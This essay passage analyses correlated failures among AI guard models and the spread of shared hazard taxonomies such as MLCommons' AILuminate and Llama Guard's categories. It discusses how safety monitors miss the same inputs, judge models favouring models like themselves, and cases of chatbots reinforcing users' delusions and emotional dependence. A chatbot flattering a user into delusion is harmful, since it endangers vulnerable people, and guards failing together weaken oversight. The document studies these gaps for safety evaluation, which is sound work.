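*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in more than 350 language models. It used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

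| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The expected agreement rates assume that when a model gets a question wrong, it picks among the wrong answers at random. Every pair of models on HuggingFace agreed more often than expected, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

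Some of the overlap arises because models are related. Two Meta models, one of which extends the other to images, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of such questions, so a deployer who chose those two for variety would have gained almost nothing, even though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

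Kim and colleagues then used a regression to separate the influences on agreement. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more. On Helm, sharing a developer was associated with only 2.2 points more. The coefficients imply that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed more than two models of average accuracy did, by about 13.5 points on Helm and about 5 points on HuggingFace.

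In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) devised a measure of similarity called CAPA, which adjusts for each model's accuracy and takes account of the probability it gives to each answer as well as its final choice. More capable models made more similar mistakes on this measure too. If the same is true of guards, variety will become harder to achieve as guards improve.

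Both groups were also interested in models that grade other models. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a model acting as judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The inflation was often greater for models from the same company as the judge.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés and job descriptions to see what correlated errors would do in practice. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got no interviews. When the firms used different language models, around 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model for the same job, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and turned away the other 75%.

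So using different models prevented most of the universal rejections, even though the models' errors were correlated. This fits the example of the 100 deployers, where using separate guards barely changed how many deployers missed a hard input, but meant that at least one deployer nearly always caught it. Rejection by everyone isn't always a mistake, since some applicants may be wrong for the job.

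In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Among the markets where firms used language models, the strongest applicants were hired most reliably when every firm used one of the latest models from five companies. These models had more correlated errors than models chosen at random, but they were also more accurate, and the greater accuracy outweighed the correlation. A deployer choosing a guard may face the same trade-off.

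This evidence has limited application to guards because most of it comes from exam questions, and the main measure does not transfer at all. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree. But a harmful message has only one wrong label, so two guards that both miss it always agree. The useful figure for guards is how often both miss, compared with some baseline.

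### The objection that the baseline decides the answer

Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure ignores differences in difficulty between questions. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) extend this point into a general objection. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers. They argue that any claim of excess agreement depends on which models and questions the researcher chooses to test, and on the choice of null model, which describes how often the models would agree if they were independent.

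Their first experiment changed only the null model. They reanalyzed the two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that models the chance of a correct answer using each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. When the null model left out difficulty, the language models looked strongly correlated, much as in the earlier papers. Adding difficulty shrank the correlations considerably, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

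The second experiment suggests that monoculture can still be present in such cases, because shared failures can be mistaken for question difficulty. Nobody knows the true difficulty of a question, so researchers infer it from which models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues did this using only OpenAI's models, any question that those models all failed looked like a hard question, and the correlation among them almost disappeared, although they probably have a lot in common. The correlation came back as the researchers added models from other companies, some of which could answer those questions.

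They found the same pattern with simpler classifiers that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty versions of one method looked unrelated when tested only alongside each other, and their similarity became visible only in a more varied group. Monoculture is therefore hardest to measure in groups whose classifiers are most alike.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain away any pattern of agreement. A null model for guards, for example, could include a separate "difficulty for guards built on Llama" for every input. The shared failures of those guards would then no longer count as correlated, even though the guards had not changed.

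Even allowing for this objection, Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists on HuggingFace. They found two clusters of models there, which corresponded to who had developed the models and what they were developed from, not to which subjects they were good at. They say the available data can't settle the question for Helm, where the models came from fewer kinds of developer.

### A fair baseline for guard models

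Adding difficulty to the null model, as Eckhardt and Lee do, changes what "independent" means. In the two-guard example, the simple baseline predicts 1% joint misses, so the observed 6.8% looks like strong correlation. A baseline that accounts for which inputs are hard predicts 6.8%, so there is no excess to explain.

Each measure suits a different purpose. A company that runs two guards in a row needs to know how often both will miss, whether the cause is a shared base model or a difficult input. The simple comparison with independence is enough to show that it should not multiply the two miss rates to get that figure. But premise 3 of the monoculture argument is that sharing causes guards to fail together, so misses that would coincide without sharing do not support it.

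The fairest test of premise 3 is therefore to compare related guards with unrelated guards on the same inputs. If two guards with the same base model miss 9% of harmful inputs together, and two unrelated guards of similar quality miss 6.8% together, the shared base model may account for the extra 2.2 points. Input difficulty affects both pairs, so it largely cancels out in the comparison.

The weak point of this comparison is its assumption that some guards are unrelated. Guards from different companies may have learned from the same public data, in which case the comparison will understate the effect of sharing. Jo and colleagues' second experiment is a reason to include classifiers that work in very different ways, and probably human reviewers too. If every guard misses a message that people easily recognise as harmful, the guards share a blind spot, and the message isn't hard to classify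 in general.

The choice of test inputs matters just as much. If the invented guards still miss 82% of hard inputs and 2% of easy ones, ρ is about 0.23 when 1% of the inputs are hard and 0.64 when 10% are. If a tester keeps only the hard inputs, ρ falls to zero because every remaining input is equally difficult, even though 67% of the inputs now get past both guards. A benchmark of only difficult attacks could therefore make guards look independent when they often miss the same attacks. Testers should publish the joint miss rate next to any correlation, and use a mixture of inputs close to what deployers receive.

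A fair comparison would set the guards' thresholds so that each blocks the same share of harmless messages, or at least report each guard's miss rate. It would also count missed harmful messages separately from wrongly blocked harmless ones, because two guards can share one kind of error without sharing the other.

Labeling errors in the test can also look like correlated failure. If the test's makers wrongly mark a harmless message as harmful, every good guard will appear to miss it. Guards will appear to fail together too when a message breaks a rule that their own policies don't contain. Two guards that both label it safe may be working as their developers intended. In that case the shared weakness is in the hazard categories, and replacing one classifier would not help.

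*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a coincident-failure ratio for a related problem, in which one AI system writes software and another checks it for flaws. The ratio divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. For the two guards, it would be 6.8% divided by 1%, or 6.8. The ratio is easier to explain than ρ, but its maximum depends on the miss rate. Two identical guards score 10 if they miss 10% of harmful inputs but only 2 if they miss half, so the ratio is unsuitable for comparing pairs with very different miss rates.

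Ghanem also recommends reporting a separate figure for each type of flaw, with a margin of error, and measuring again whenever one of the models changes. For guards, that would mean a figure for each hazard category and preferably each language, since two guards' failures could be nearly independent on English threats and almost identical on Thai ones. These figures would require a lot of labelled data. If each guard misses 10% of the 200 harmful examples in a category, two independent guards would be expected to share only two misses, and a few wrong labels could double that number.

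## How shared hazard categories spread

A gap in the hazard categories affects more developers if they are converging on the same list (premise 1). The obvious candidate is the MLCommons taxonomy, which Meta adopted for Llama Guard.

### From 13 categories to 12

MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a project that has measured the speed of AI systems since 2018. It formed a working group on AI safety at the end of 2023 and released version 0.5 of a safety benchmark on 16 April 2024. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) describes the group as "collectively committed to building a standard approach to measuring AI safety".

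The taxonomy in that version had 13 categories. A few of the paper's authors drafted most of it over ten weeks, and the rest of the group commented at weekly meetings. Vidgen and colleagues report reviewing more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewing 12 civil society experts from outside the group. A category qualified if the harm was widely recognised as illegal across countries, or if it posed especially high risks to society or individuals. The benchmark had test prompts for only seven categories, and Vidgen and colleagues warned readers not to use it to assess the safety of real systems.

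The full version, AILuminate 1.0, followed in December 2024. As Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain, it sorts 12 categories into three groups:

- **Physical hazards:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Nonphysical hazards:** intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, and privacy.
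- **Contextual hazards:** specialized advice and sexual content.

The thirteenth category, elections, became part of specialized advice, which also covers medical, legal and financial questions. Contextual hazards are harmful only in some products, so a deployer can leave them out of a test. Erotica, for example, is unacceptable in an app for children but may be what another service sells.

Anyone could join the working group, though most members were researchers and engineers. Volunteers led its eight teams, and the group decided by consensus on design questions, including which hazards to test. Many contributors worked for companies that sell AI systems or the chips that run them, such as Google, Meta and NVIDIA. A group this varied presumably agrees most easily on hazards that nobody disputes, and Ghosh and colleagues describe the physical and nonphysical categories as a minimum that some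 companies will exceed.

The group wanted its taxonomy to be widely adopted from the start. Its three stated objectives are to enable an international standard for a set of hazards, to get industry, academia and civil society to use it, and to encourage collaboration. The group wanted the taxonomy to be simple so that all three sectors would use it.

### The version inside Llama Guard

Meta released Llama Guard 2 two days after MLCommons announced version 0.5, and had already trained it on the new categories. Meta was not an outside adopter, because several of its employees had helped write the MLCommons paper. They included Brian Fuller and Davide Testuggine, who had also co-written the original Llama Guard paper.

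Meta used 11 of the 13 categories. It left out elections and defamation because detecting them requires up-to-date facts and a way to check whether a statement is true. Three months later, Meta restored both in Llama Guard 3 and added a category of its own, code interpreter abuse, for attempts to misuse a chatbot's ability to run programs. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists the same 14 categories.

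| List | Released | Categories | Elections | Defamation | Code interpreter abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons v0.5 | April 2024 | 13 | Separate | Separate | No |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | 11 | Left out | Left out | No |
| Llama Guard 3 | July 2024 | 14 | Separate | Separate | Yes |
| AILuminate 1.0 | December 2024 | 12 | In specialized advice | Separate | No |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | 14 | Separate | Separate | Yes |

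Llama Guard 4 came out four months after MLCommons had merged elections into specialized advice, but it kept elections as a separate category. The two lists also have different rules. Llama Guard 4's policy forbids factually incorrect information about elections, while human raters for MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark must ignore accuracy in the merged category and check only whether an answer that gives advice carries a disclaimer.

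The hazard lists used by AILuminate and Llama Guard 4 come from the same draft and have nearly identical category names, but they can classify the same response differently. If a chatbot gives the correct opening hours of a polling station without a disclaimer, the response is a violation under AILuminate's standard but not under Llama Guard 4's elections rule. If the chatbot gives the wrong hours but advises the user to check with an official source, the response violates Llama Guard 4's rule but not AILuminate's standard.

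Other differences are smaller. Llama Guard 4 includes prostitution among sex-related crimes, as version 0.5 of the MLCommons taxonomy did. AILuminate 1.0 leaves it out of its examples and lists the sharing of intimate images without consent instead. So a count of developers who "use the MLCommons taxonomy" overstates how much their policies agree.

People have started to mistake Meta's version of the taxonomy for the original. Mozilla.ai's documentation for its library of guard models says that Llama Guard, the model Inan and colleagues introduced, checks messages against "the 14-category MLCommons hazard taxonomy". MLCommons' own lists had 13 categories and then 12, and Meta added the fourteenth.

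### Guides, test tools and governments

Developers also encounter the categories outside guard models, for example in the trust and safety guide from the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that IBM and Meta launched in 2023. The guide's earlier page, *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards*, summarised the seven categories that version 0.5 tested, and the AI Alliance later updated the guide to cover AILuminate 1.0.

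Akka's commercial testing tool tags each test with categories from AILuminate 1.1, which Akka's *Hazard reference* calls the "primary hazard taxonomy." The tool also uses a second taxonomy. Akka's definitions still differ slightly from AILuminate's, since its short description of nonviolent crimes includes defamation, which has its own category in AILuminate.

MLCommons' most important government link is with Singapore. In May 2024 it signed an agreement with the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The stated aim was a "globally accepted baseline approach to safety testing" (press release reposted by Mammoth Times, 2024). The foundation has since helped extend the benchmark to Chinese and promote it in Asia. The two partners released a French version at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, and that May MLCommons announced a partnership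 with Nasscom, India's technology trade association, modelled on the one with Singapore (Mammoth Times, 2025).

MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that MLCommons had benchmarked 109 models by May 2026. It also names organisations whose people have taken part in the working group, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. Taking part is weak evidence of adoption, because a company can send an engineer to weekly meetings and still use a different list of hazard categories for its own filters.

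MLCommons's 2026 releases mostly built on the existing list. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, to give companies a structured way to check how reliable AI systems are. A second benchmark tests whether models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. MLCommons had planned to finish version 1.0 in the first quarter of the year, but in June it still listed version 0.5 as a draft. That draft keeps the AILuminate taxonomy. MLCommons has also been developing tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. MLCommons (2025) started that work with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others.

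New benchmarks and programmes based on the MLCommons hazard list keep appearing, while the list itself has hardly changed since 2024. Each one gives developers another reason to use the list and makes revising it more awkward for MLCommons.

### Why a list persists

The economist Paul David gave the classic account of this kind of persistence in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He asked why a typewriter layout from the 1870s had outlived the machines it was made for. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Retraining a typist cost far more than altering a keyboard, so the layout stayed.

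Labelling the data is the expensive part of building a guard model, because someone has to decide, for many thousands of messages, whether each one breaks the policy. Meta did this once, when it relabelled the original Llama Guard's training data for the 11 new categories. It then trained Llama Guard 4 on a blend of data from two versions of Llama Guard 3. To adopt AILuminate's new rule on elections, Meta would have had to review the election examples again. The cost of relabelling is a plausible reason for keeping the old category, but Meta hasn't said why it did so.

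An older version's persistence doesn't prove that it is worse than the alternatives. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a better keyboard than QWERTY was poor. Meta may likewise have done well to keep the older version, since a rule against false polling dates is arguably more useful to voters than a rule that requires disclaimers.

W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) has a simple model of how one option takes over. To apply it to hazard taxonomies, suppose that some guard developers prefer list A and others prefer list B, and that they choose one after another in random order. Each developer gains g from using the list it prefers. It also gains k for every earlier developer that chose the same list, because each of them adds data, tools and scores to compare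 with. A developer that prefers B will still choose A if

k(nA − nB) > g

where nA and nB are the numbers of developers that have already chosen each list. If g is 10 and k is 2, everyone chooses A once it is more than five developers ahead. Each newcomer then widens the lead. Arthur showed that if developers keep arriving at random, one list or the other will eventually get far enough ahead, and that early luck can decide which.

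The outcome depends heavily on k. If each earlier adopter were worth only 0.1, list A would need a lead of more than 100 adopters. There may never be that many developers of guard models, in which case several lists could coexist indefinitely.

Making lists easier to translate lowers k, because developers no longer need to use the same list to get most of the benefit. Singapore has done this with broader rules on AI governance. The AI Verify Foundation describes "crosswalks" that map Singapore's testing framework onto two documents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so a company working in both countries can see which requirements match. The small classifier that maps its seven categories onto AILuminate's 12 codes is another example. But even if a crosswalk matches "elections" with "specialized advice", the labels can still disagree, because one depends on accuracy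 and the other on a disclaimer.

Arthur also assumed that nobody was promoting either technology, which isn't true of the MLCommons list. Its early lead came from planning more than luck, since a company that helped write the list put it into a free and popular guard model within days.

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave a different explanation for why organisations end up alike. They argued that organisations often copy one another without becoming more efficient. Managers who are unsure what to do imitate organisations that seem successful. People in the same profession share training and contacts, and carry the same ideas to their employers. Governments and powerful customers can also insist on a particular practice.

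All of this could help a hazard taxonomy spread. A small company usually can't predict which harms its customers or a court will care about, and a list backed by Google and Microsoft is easy to defend if something goes wrong. The MLCommons meetings, which typically had more than 100 participants in the group's first months, look very much like the professional contacts that DiMaggio and Powell had in mind. But it's hard to tell imitation from good judgement from outside. Akka may have copied a respected list, or compared several and found this one the most practical.

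Official standards could add pressure to adopt shared categories. MLCommons reports that two standards cite its benchmarks as examples of standardized testing, and that it is contributing to ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard on what makes a good benchmark. These citations don't require anyone to use AILuminate, but they give a cautious compliance officer a reason to choose it over a hazard list that no standard mentions.

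### The case for a common list

Supporters of common categories have reasons beyond inertia or imitation. The most practical is that nobody can compare guard models that enforce different policies. For example, when Meta tested the original Llama Guard on data labelled with the 11 new categories, the model's F1 was 0.665, against 0.915 for Llama Guard 2. Meta pointed out that the older model had learned only six categories, so part of the gap reflects the change in categories.

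The choice of policy can also favour the newer model's rivals. On BeaverTails, a public dataset with a lower bar for what counts as unsafe, Llama Guard 2 scored 0.736 and a competitor trained partly on BeaverTails scored 0.849. After Meta also trained Llama Guard 2 on BeaverTails, its score rose to 0.852, and the share of safe items it flagged rose from 5.9% to 10.1%. Most of the apparent difference in quality between the two guards came from a difference in policy. In its model card for Llama Guard 3, Meta argued that such problems highlight "the need for industry standards".

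This argument is sound, but the benefit has been slow to arrive. A year after adopting the MLCommons categories, Meta published no comparison between Llama Guard 4 and competing guards, because those guards were "typically not aligned with the specific safety policy" that Llama Guard 4 was trained on.

Buyers have a similar problem, since a hospital that wants a chatbot can't easily compare two suppliers if one reports results for "dangerous content" and the other for "criminal planning". According to Vidgen and colleagues, companies that build products on other firms' models want to compare those models and decide whether to add safety filters. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) also presents the benchmark as a response to buyers who need to limit their risk while regulation is still being developed.

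Ghosh and colleagues hope for "a common language and a common ground for minimal safety". Camille François, a professor at Columbia University, likewise says in insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) that AILuminate will give an "often-fractured AI safety ecosystem" a shared foundation. Peter Mattson, who works at Google and is president of MLCommons, sees "significant interest" around the world in a common approach. They are promoting their own project, or at least welcoming it at its launch, but the need they describe is real, because without agreed names two companies that discover the same weakness may not realise it is the same one.

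A common list also saves work. The MLCommons group read dozens of taxonomies, datasets and policy papers before choosing its categories, and few start-ups could do the same. The shared list probably covers more than one a deployer would write quickly on its own.

MLCommons claims that common tests make a whole industry safer. It compares its work to the New Car Assessment Program, which publishes crash-test ratings, and says that five-star cars went from almost none to more than 86% of sales in one large market. It also says that its MLPerf benchmark has "helped drive" an almost fiftyfold improvement in speed. Both figures suggest that companies respond to published scores. They are weaker evidence about hazard categories, because speed has an agreed unit and a crash test measures forces on a dummy, while people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

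Companies may also respond to a score by tailoring their models to the test. To prevent this, MLCommons's rules for version 0.5 forbid developers to study the topics within each category and train a model to refuse just those topics. For the same reason, MLCommons keeps secret the official AILuminate prompts and the exact make-up of the judge that marks the answers. But the categories are public, so a developer that wants a good grade knows which hazards to work on and which ones won't affect the grade.

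### Lists from other places

Many new guard models have not adopted the MLCommons taxonomy. They would be doing so almost automatically if it had locked in as Arthur's model allows. YuFeng-XGuard, a guard model from Alibaba, and ConsisGuard instead use the taxonomy of S-Eval, a safety benchmark developed by researchers at Alibaba and Zhejiang University. Like Meta, Alibaba helped write a benchmark and then built its categories into a guard. But Alibaba's guards don't all use the same categories. Its Qwen3Guard has a different list, which includes the category for politically sensitive topics. Opir also has its own taxonomy, with 996 labels.

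Some developers no longer treat the list as fixed. NVIDIA offers a guard model that takes its hazard categories from its instructions, including categories that were not in its training data. A deployer can give such a guard the MLCommons list, a company policy, or a mix of the two. This option doesn't guarantee variety, since busy deployers may well keep the developer's example list.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a database of more than 1,600 risks from 65 published frameworks. The number of frameworks is weak evidence of how much convergence there is in practice, because many of them cover subjects that no message filter could detect, such as the effects of AI on employment, and a framework can be published without anybody building a product on it.

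A more serious competitor appeared on 1 December 2026, when Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, launched its Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy. The company developed it with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from two dozen other organisations, including Cisco, Hugging Face, Scale and CrowdStrike. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) divides the taxonomy into five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human–AI interaction, and bias. The taxonomy covers several risks that have no category in AILuminate, such as theft of the model itself and designs that manipulate users.

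NVIDIA and Microsoft are also on MLCommons' list of participants, so large companies are evidently willing to support more than one taxonomy. Doing so takes them little effort and protects them whichever taxonomy prevails. It is also evidence that neither taxonomy has yet become the one everyone must use.

The new taxonomy looks less like a rival in its first application, a Safety Index that Artificial Analysis released alongside it. The index scores how well models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. It starts with "near universally condemned" harms, in areas such as offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. AILuminate covers all of these, with hacking under nonviolent crimes. Most of the areas that would set the new taxonomy apart, such as bias and manipulation, are due in later versions.

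In June 2026 the Linux Foundation launched the Appia Foundation to turn international standards into criteria that assessors can check. The Linux Foundation (2026) describes Appia as a connecting layer, so it may link existing hazard lists instead of adding another.

### Convergence by rule in China

The Chinese government imposes shared hazard categories, which MLCommons can only encourage. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in February 2024. An appendix lists 31 safety risks in five groups. The first group, violations of "core socialist values", includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and inciting people to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations such as breaches of trade secrets, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable output in sensitive services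 such as medical advice.

The document also specifies how to test for these risks. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment before launch. The requirements became a national standard in 2025. Ignoring the official list could keep a Chinese company's product off the market, so the company has little reason to wait and see which list its competitors prefer. This is a clear example of the government pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described.

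Official rules set a minimum list of risks to handle, but taxonomies can still differ, as Alibaba's two guards show. A developer can arrange its categories however it likes, provided the deployer can still demonstrate that the product handles the required risks. The Chinese minimum differs from the MLCommons minimum most sharply on political speech. For example, a request for an essay criticising the Communist Party might breach the Chinese rules, but no AILuminate category prohibits it.

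### One core and several centres

Shared hazard categories therefore have at least two established centres, and perhaps an emerging third. Outside China, the MLCommons taxonomy is the closest thing to a default, especially for open guard models and the tools around them. In China, the default is the government's list. The possible third centre, the Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy, is only days old, and it is too early to say whether anyone will train a guard model on it.

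The lists overlap most on hazards that almost everyone condemns, such as terrorism. They diverge on politics, sex, professional advice and newer risks. Part of the overlap would exist without copying, because people who independently list serious harms will all include bomb-making. Vidgen and colleagues found similar categories when they compared their draft with 17 other taxonomies, before anyone could have copied theirs.

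Premise 1 is therefore true in a limited form. Developers have largely converged on the main subjects, and many open guards outside China use the same names for them. The rules under those names are much less consistent, as the polling-station example shows. Public documents also show only which categories developers build into their guards, not which ones deployers switch on, rewrite or ignore, so nobody can say what share of chat products run on the same list.

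The elections category also suggests that a shared mistake would be hardest to fix in guard models, which keep the definitions they learned in training. If the 2024 draft contained an error, MLCommons could correct it in the next edition once its members agreed, but each copy of Llama Guard would keep the error until Meta retrained the model and deployers installed the new version.

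## Harms that the shared categories leave out

Suppose a chatbot spends three weeks assuring a man that he has discovered a new kind of mathematics that will change the world. None of AILuminate's 12 categories covers this, so a guard that enforced all 12 perfectly would label every reply safe. This is a shared omission, a harm that no safeguard flags because no category covers it.

In an ordinary miss, the policy forbids a message but the classifier fails to recognise it. Testers can find such misses by comparing the classifier's labels with the correct ones, and developers can add the missed messages to the training data. Neither step works for a harm that the shared categories leave out if the correct labels come from those same categories.

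In a hypothetical set of 1,000 harmful messages, 50 involve a harm that isn't on the list. A guard misses all 50 and 10% of the other 950, for a total of 145, or 14.5%. A benchmark built on the same list labels the 50 harmless or leaves them out, so it reports a miss rate of 10%. If the developer retrains the guard and halves its misses among the 950, the reported rate falls to 5%, but the true rate is still almost 10%.

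Retraining can even entrench the problem. Anyone who labels new data under the same policy will mark the man's conversation as safe, which trains the guard to let similar replies through. Comparing several guards doesn't help either, because they all give the same labels as the test's answer key.

### A wrong dose with a disclaimer

A category's rules can also allow a harm that the category seems to cover. AILuminate applies the same rule to medical advice as to advice about elections, and a response passes if it includes a disclaimer, even if the advice is inaccurate.

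Suppose a parent asks how much liquid paracetamol to give a two-year-old.

| Chatbot's answer | Disclaimer | Verdict under AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | Yes | Acceptable |
| Correct dose | No | Unacceptable |
| Ten times the correct dose | Yes | Acceptable |
| Ten times the correct dose | No | Unacceptable |

The verdict depends on whether the chatbot includes a disclaimer. The category for suicide and self-harm doesn't apply, because nobody intends any harm. Even with a disclaimer, the overdose advice might still fail if the chatbot also called the dose perfectly safe, because the rule separately mentions statements that dangerous activities or objects are categorically safe.

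A paediatrician working as a rater would have to pass the third answer, because the instructions tell raters to put aside their own views and apply the policy. The rule presumably exists because any rater can spot a disclaimer but few can check a dose, so labels would be inconsistent if they depended on each rater's medical knowledge.

Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the AILuminate benchmark ignores. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* treats accuracy as part of usefulness, separate from hazardous behaviour. That separation makes sense for film recommendations, but an inaccurate dose recommendation from a chatbot is itself a hazard.

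The same page defines a "Good" grade as the minimum acceptable level of safety for a general-purpose chatbot. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models have earned "Good" or "Very Good". Such a grade only shows how often a model includes the disclaimer, but a hospital could easily take it as evidence about the model's medical answers.

### The limits that MLCommons states

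Ghosh and colleagues state several other limits of the benchmark. It tests one prompt and one response at a time and has no category for bias. Its prompts and guidelines are written in American English and follow US cultural norms. There was also no public comment period in which outsiders could formally point out missing hazards.

The restriction to single exchanges matters a great deal for some harms. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models as AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Another model played the user, with an invented background and a scenario designed to provoke a particular kind of bad behaviour, and a third judged the conversation. The companions behaved harmfully in 9.8% of conversations with one exchange and 28.1% of those with seven.

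Among the seven-exchange conversations that went wrong, only 16% did so in the companion's first reply, so a test of opening replies would have missed the other 84%. This delay matters more here than the failure rates, which are probably higher than in ordinary use because the simulated users were deliberately applying pressure.

Guard models don't necessarily have the same limit, since Llama Guard reads the earlier conversation as well as the newest message. But a developer that relies on AILuminate's grades won't learn whether its safeguards still work in the tenth exchange.

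Bias would be difficult for a guard to detect even if the guard had a category for it. In an exploratory study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in gender and compare the tone of the replies. A chatbot may reply warmly about a girl who wants to dance and coolly about a boy who wants the same, though each reply is harmless on its own. A guard that checks one conversation at a time would miss this bias because it appears only when the replies are compared.

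Artificial Analysis made a similar choice when it postponed covering bias and manipulation because it considered the correct response "a matter of judgment". It could have made this choice without copying MLCommons, since any group finds it hard to agree on disputed harms. Separate lists can therefore have the same gaps, much as separately built guards can miss the same difficult messages.

Artificial Analysis also postpones coverage of malicious tool calls, in which an AI agent uses software to do something harmful. These don't fit well into lists of harmful content. The command to delete a folder is the same whether the folder contains rubbish or a company's only customer records, so a guard needs information about what the command will do. Llama Guard's category for code interpreter abuse covers misuse by users, not damage an agent does while carrying out a legitimate request.

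### Delusions and emotional dependence

The clearest recent examples of omitted harms are chatbots encouraging delusions and people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. Both became prominent after MLCommons had settled its list, but a court had documented a related case earlier.

On Christmas Day 2021, royal protection officers stopped Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he had gone with a crossbow to kill the Queen. *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* (Singleton, Gerken and McMahon, BBC News, 2023) reports that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he had created on the app Replika, and that the court heard of his "emotional and sexual relationship" with it.

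The case doesn't establish that a chatbot can cause psychosis. Mr Justice Hilliard noted that he had heard conflicting psychiatric evidence about Chail's state of mind (*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, 2023). Gizmodo quotes him as saying that Chail had lost touch with reality and "became psychotic". But anyone drafting a list of hazards after October 2023 could have read about the case, and MLCommons published its first list six months later.

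Under AILuminate, a reply that endorsed killing the Queen would violate the rule on violent crimes. Replies that only deepened Chail's attachment, or went along with a false belief unrelated to violence, would not violate any rule.

Wider attention came in mid-2025. The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025) describes Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets until he asked it about the theory that we live in a simulation. In May 2025, according to Michigan Public (2026), a Toronto recruiter named Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi, and it was soon telling him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world.

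In July 2025, *Technological folie à deux* warned that tests with short simulated chats may not predict what happens in conversations that last for days. In September, *The Psychogenic Machine* introduced a benchmark of 12-step conversations and presented its results as the first systematic evidence that language models reinforce delusions.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first results on two new sets of test conversations, one covering emotional reliance on ChatGPT and the other covering users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August model, released before these tests existed, with an updated model from October. Each score is the percentage of replies that OpenAI's automatic graders did not mark as unsafe.

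| Test set | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Eleven older categories | 65.3% to 93.3% | 70.6% to 95.9% |

The August model did worst in the two areas OpenAI had not been testing in this way, and those areas improved most once it started. This is the best available evidence that a missing category can hide a serious weakness. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models handled badly, which lowered the August scores. But OpenAI says it built the older test sets the same way.

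OpenAI also wrote the new tests, trained the new model and supplied the graders, so some of the improvement may be specific to the tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports smaller gains when clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. They found 39% fewer undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations and 42% fewer in conversations about emotional reliance.

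OpenAI published its test results nearly four years after Chail's arrest, two years after his sentencing, and about four months after the press reports of June 2025. Publicity seems to have influenced the timing of the test more than the first documented case did.

The small number of conversations involved may help explain the delay. OpenAI estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment. At 700 and 1,500 people per million users, these groups are too small to stand out in a random sample of chats, but they still include many people on a popular service.

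Some researchers already had suitable categories for the harms missing from the lists that many developers shared. *DialogGuard* (2025) takes its definitions of psychological harm and mental manipulation from PKU-SafeRLHF, an earlier dataset for training models to be safe. Liao and colleagues use a 2025 list of companion harms that includes manipulation and control.

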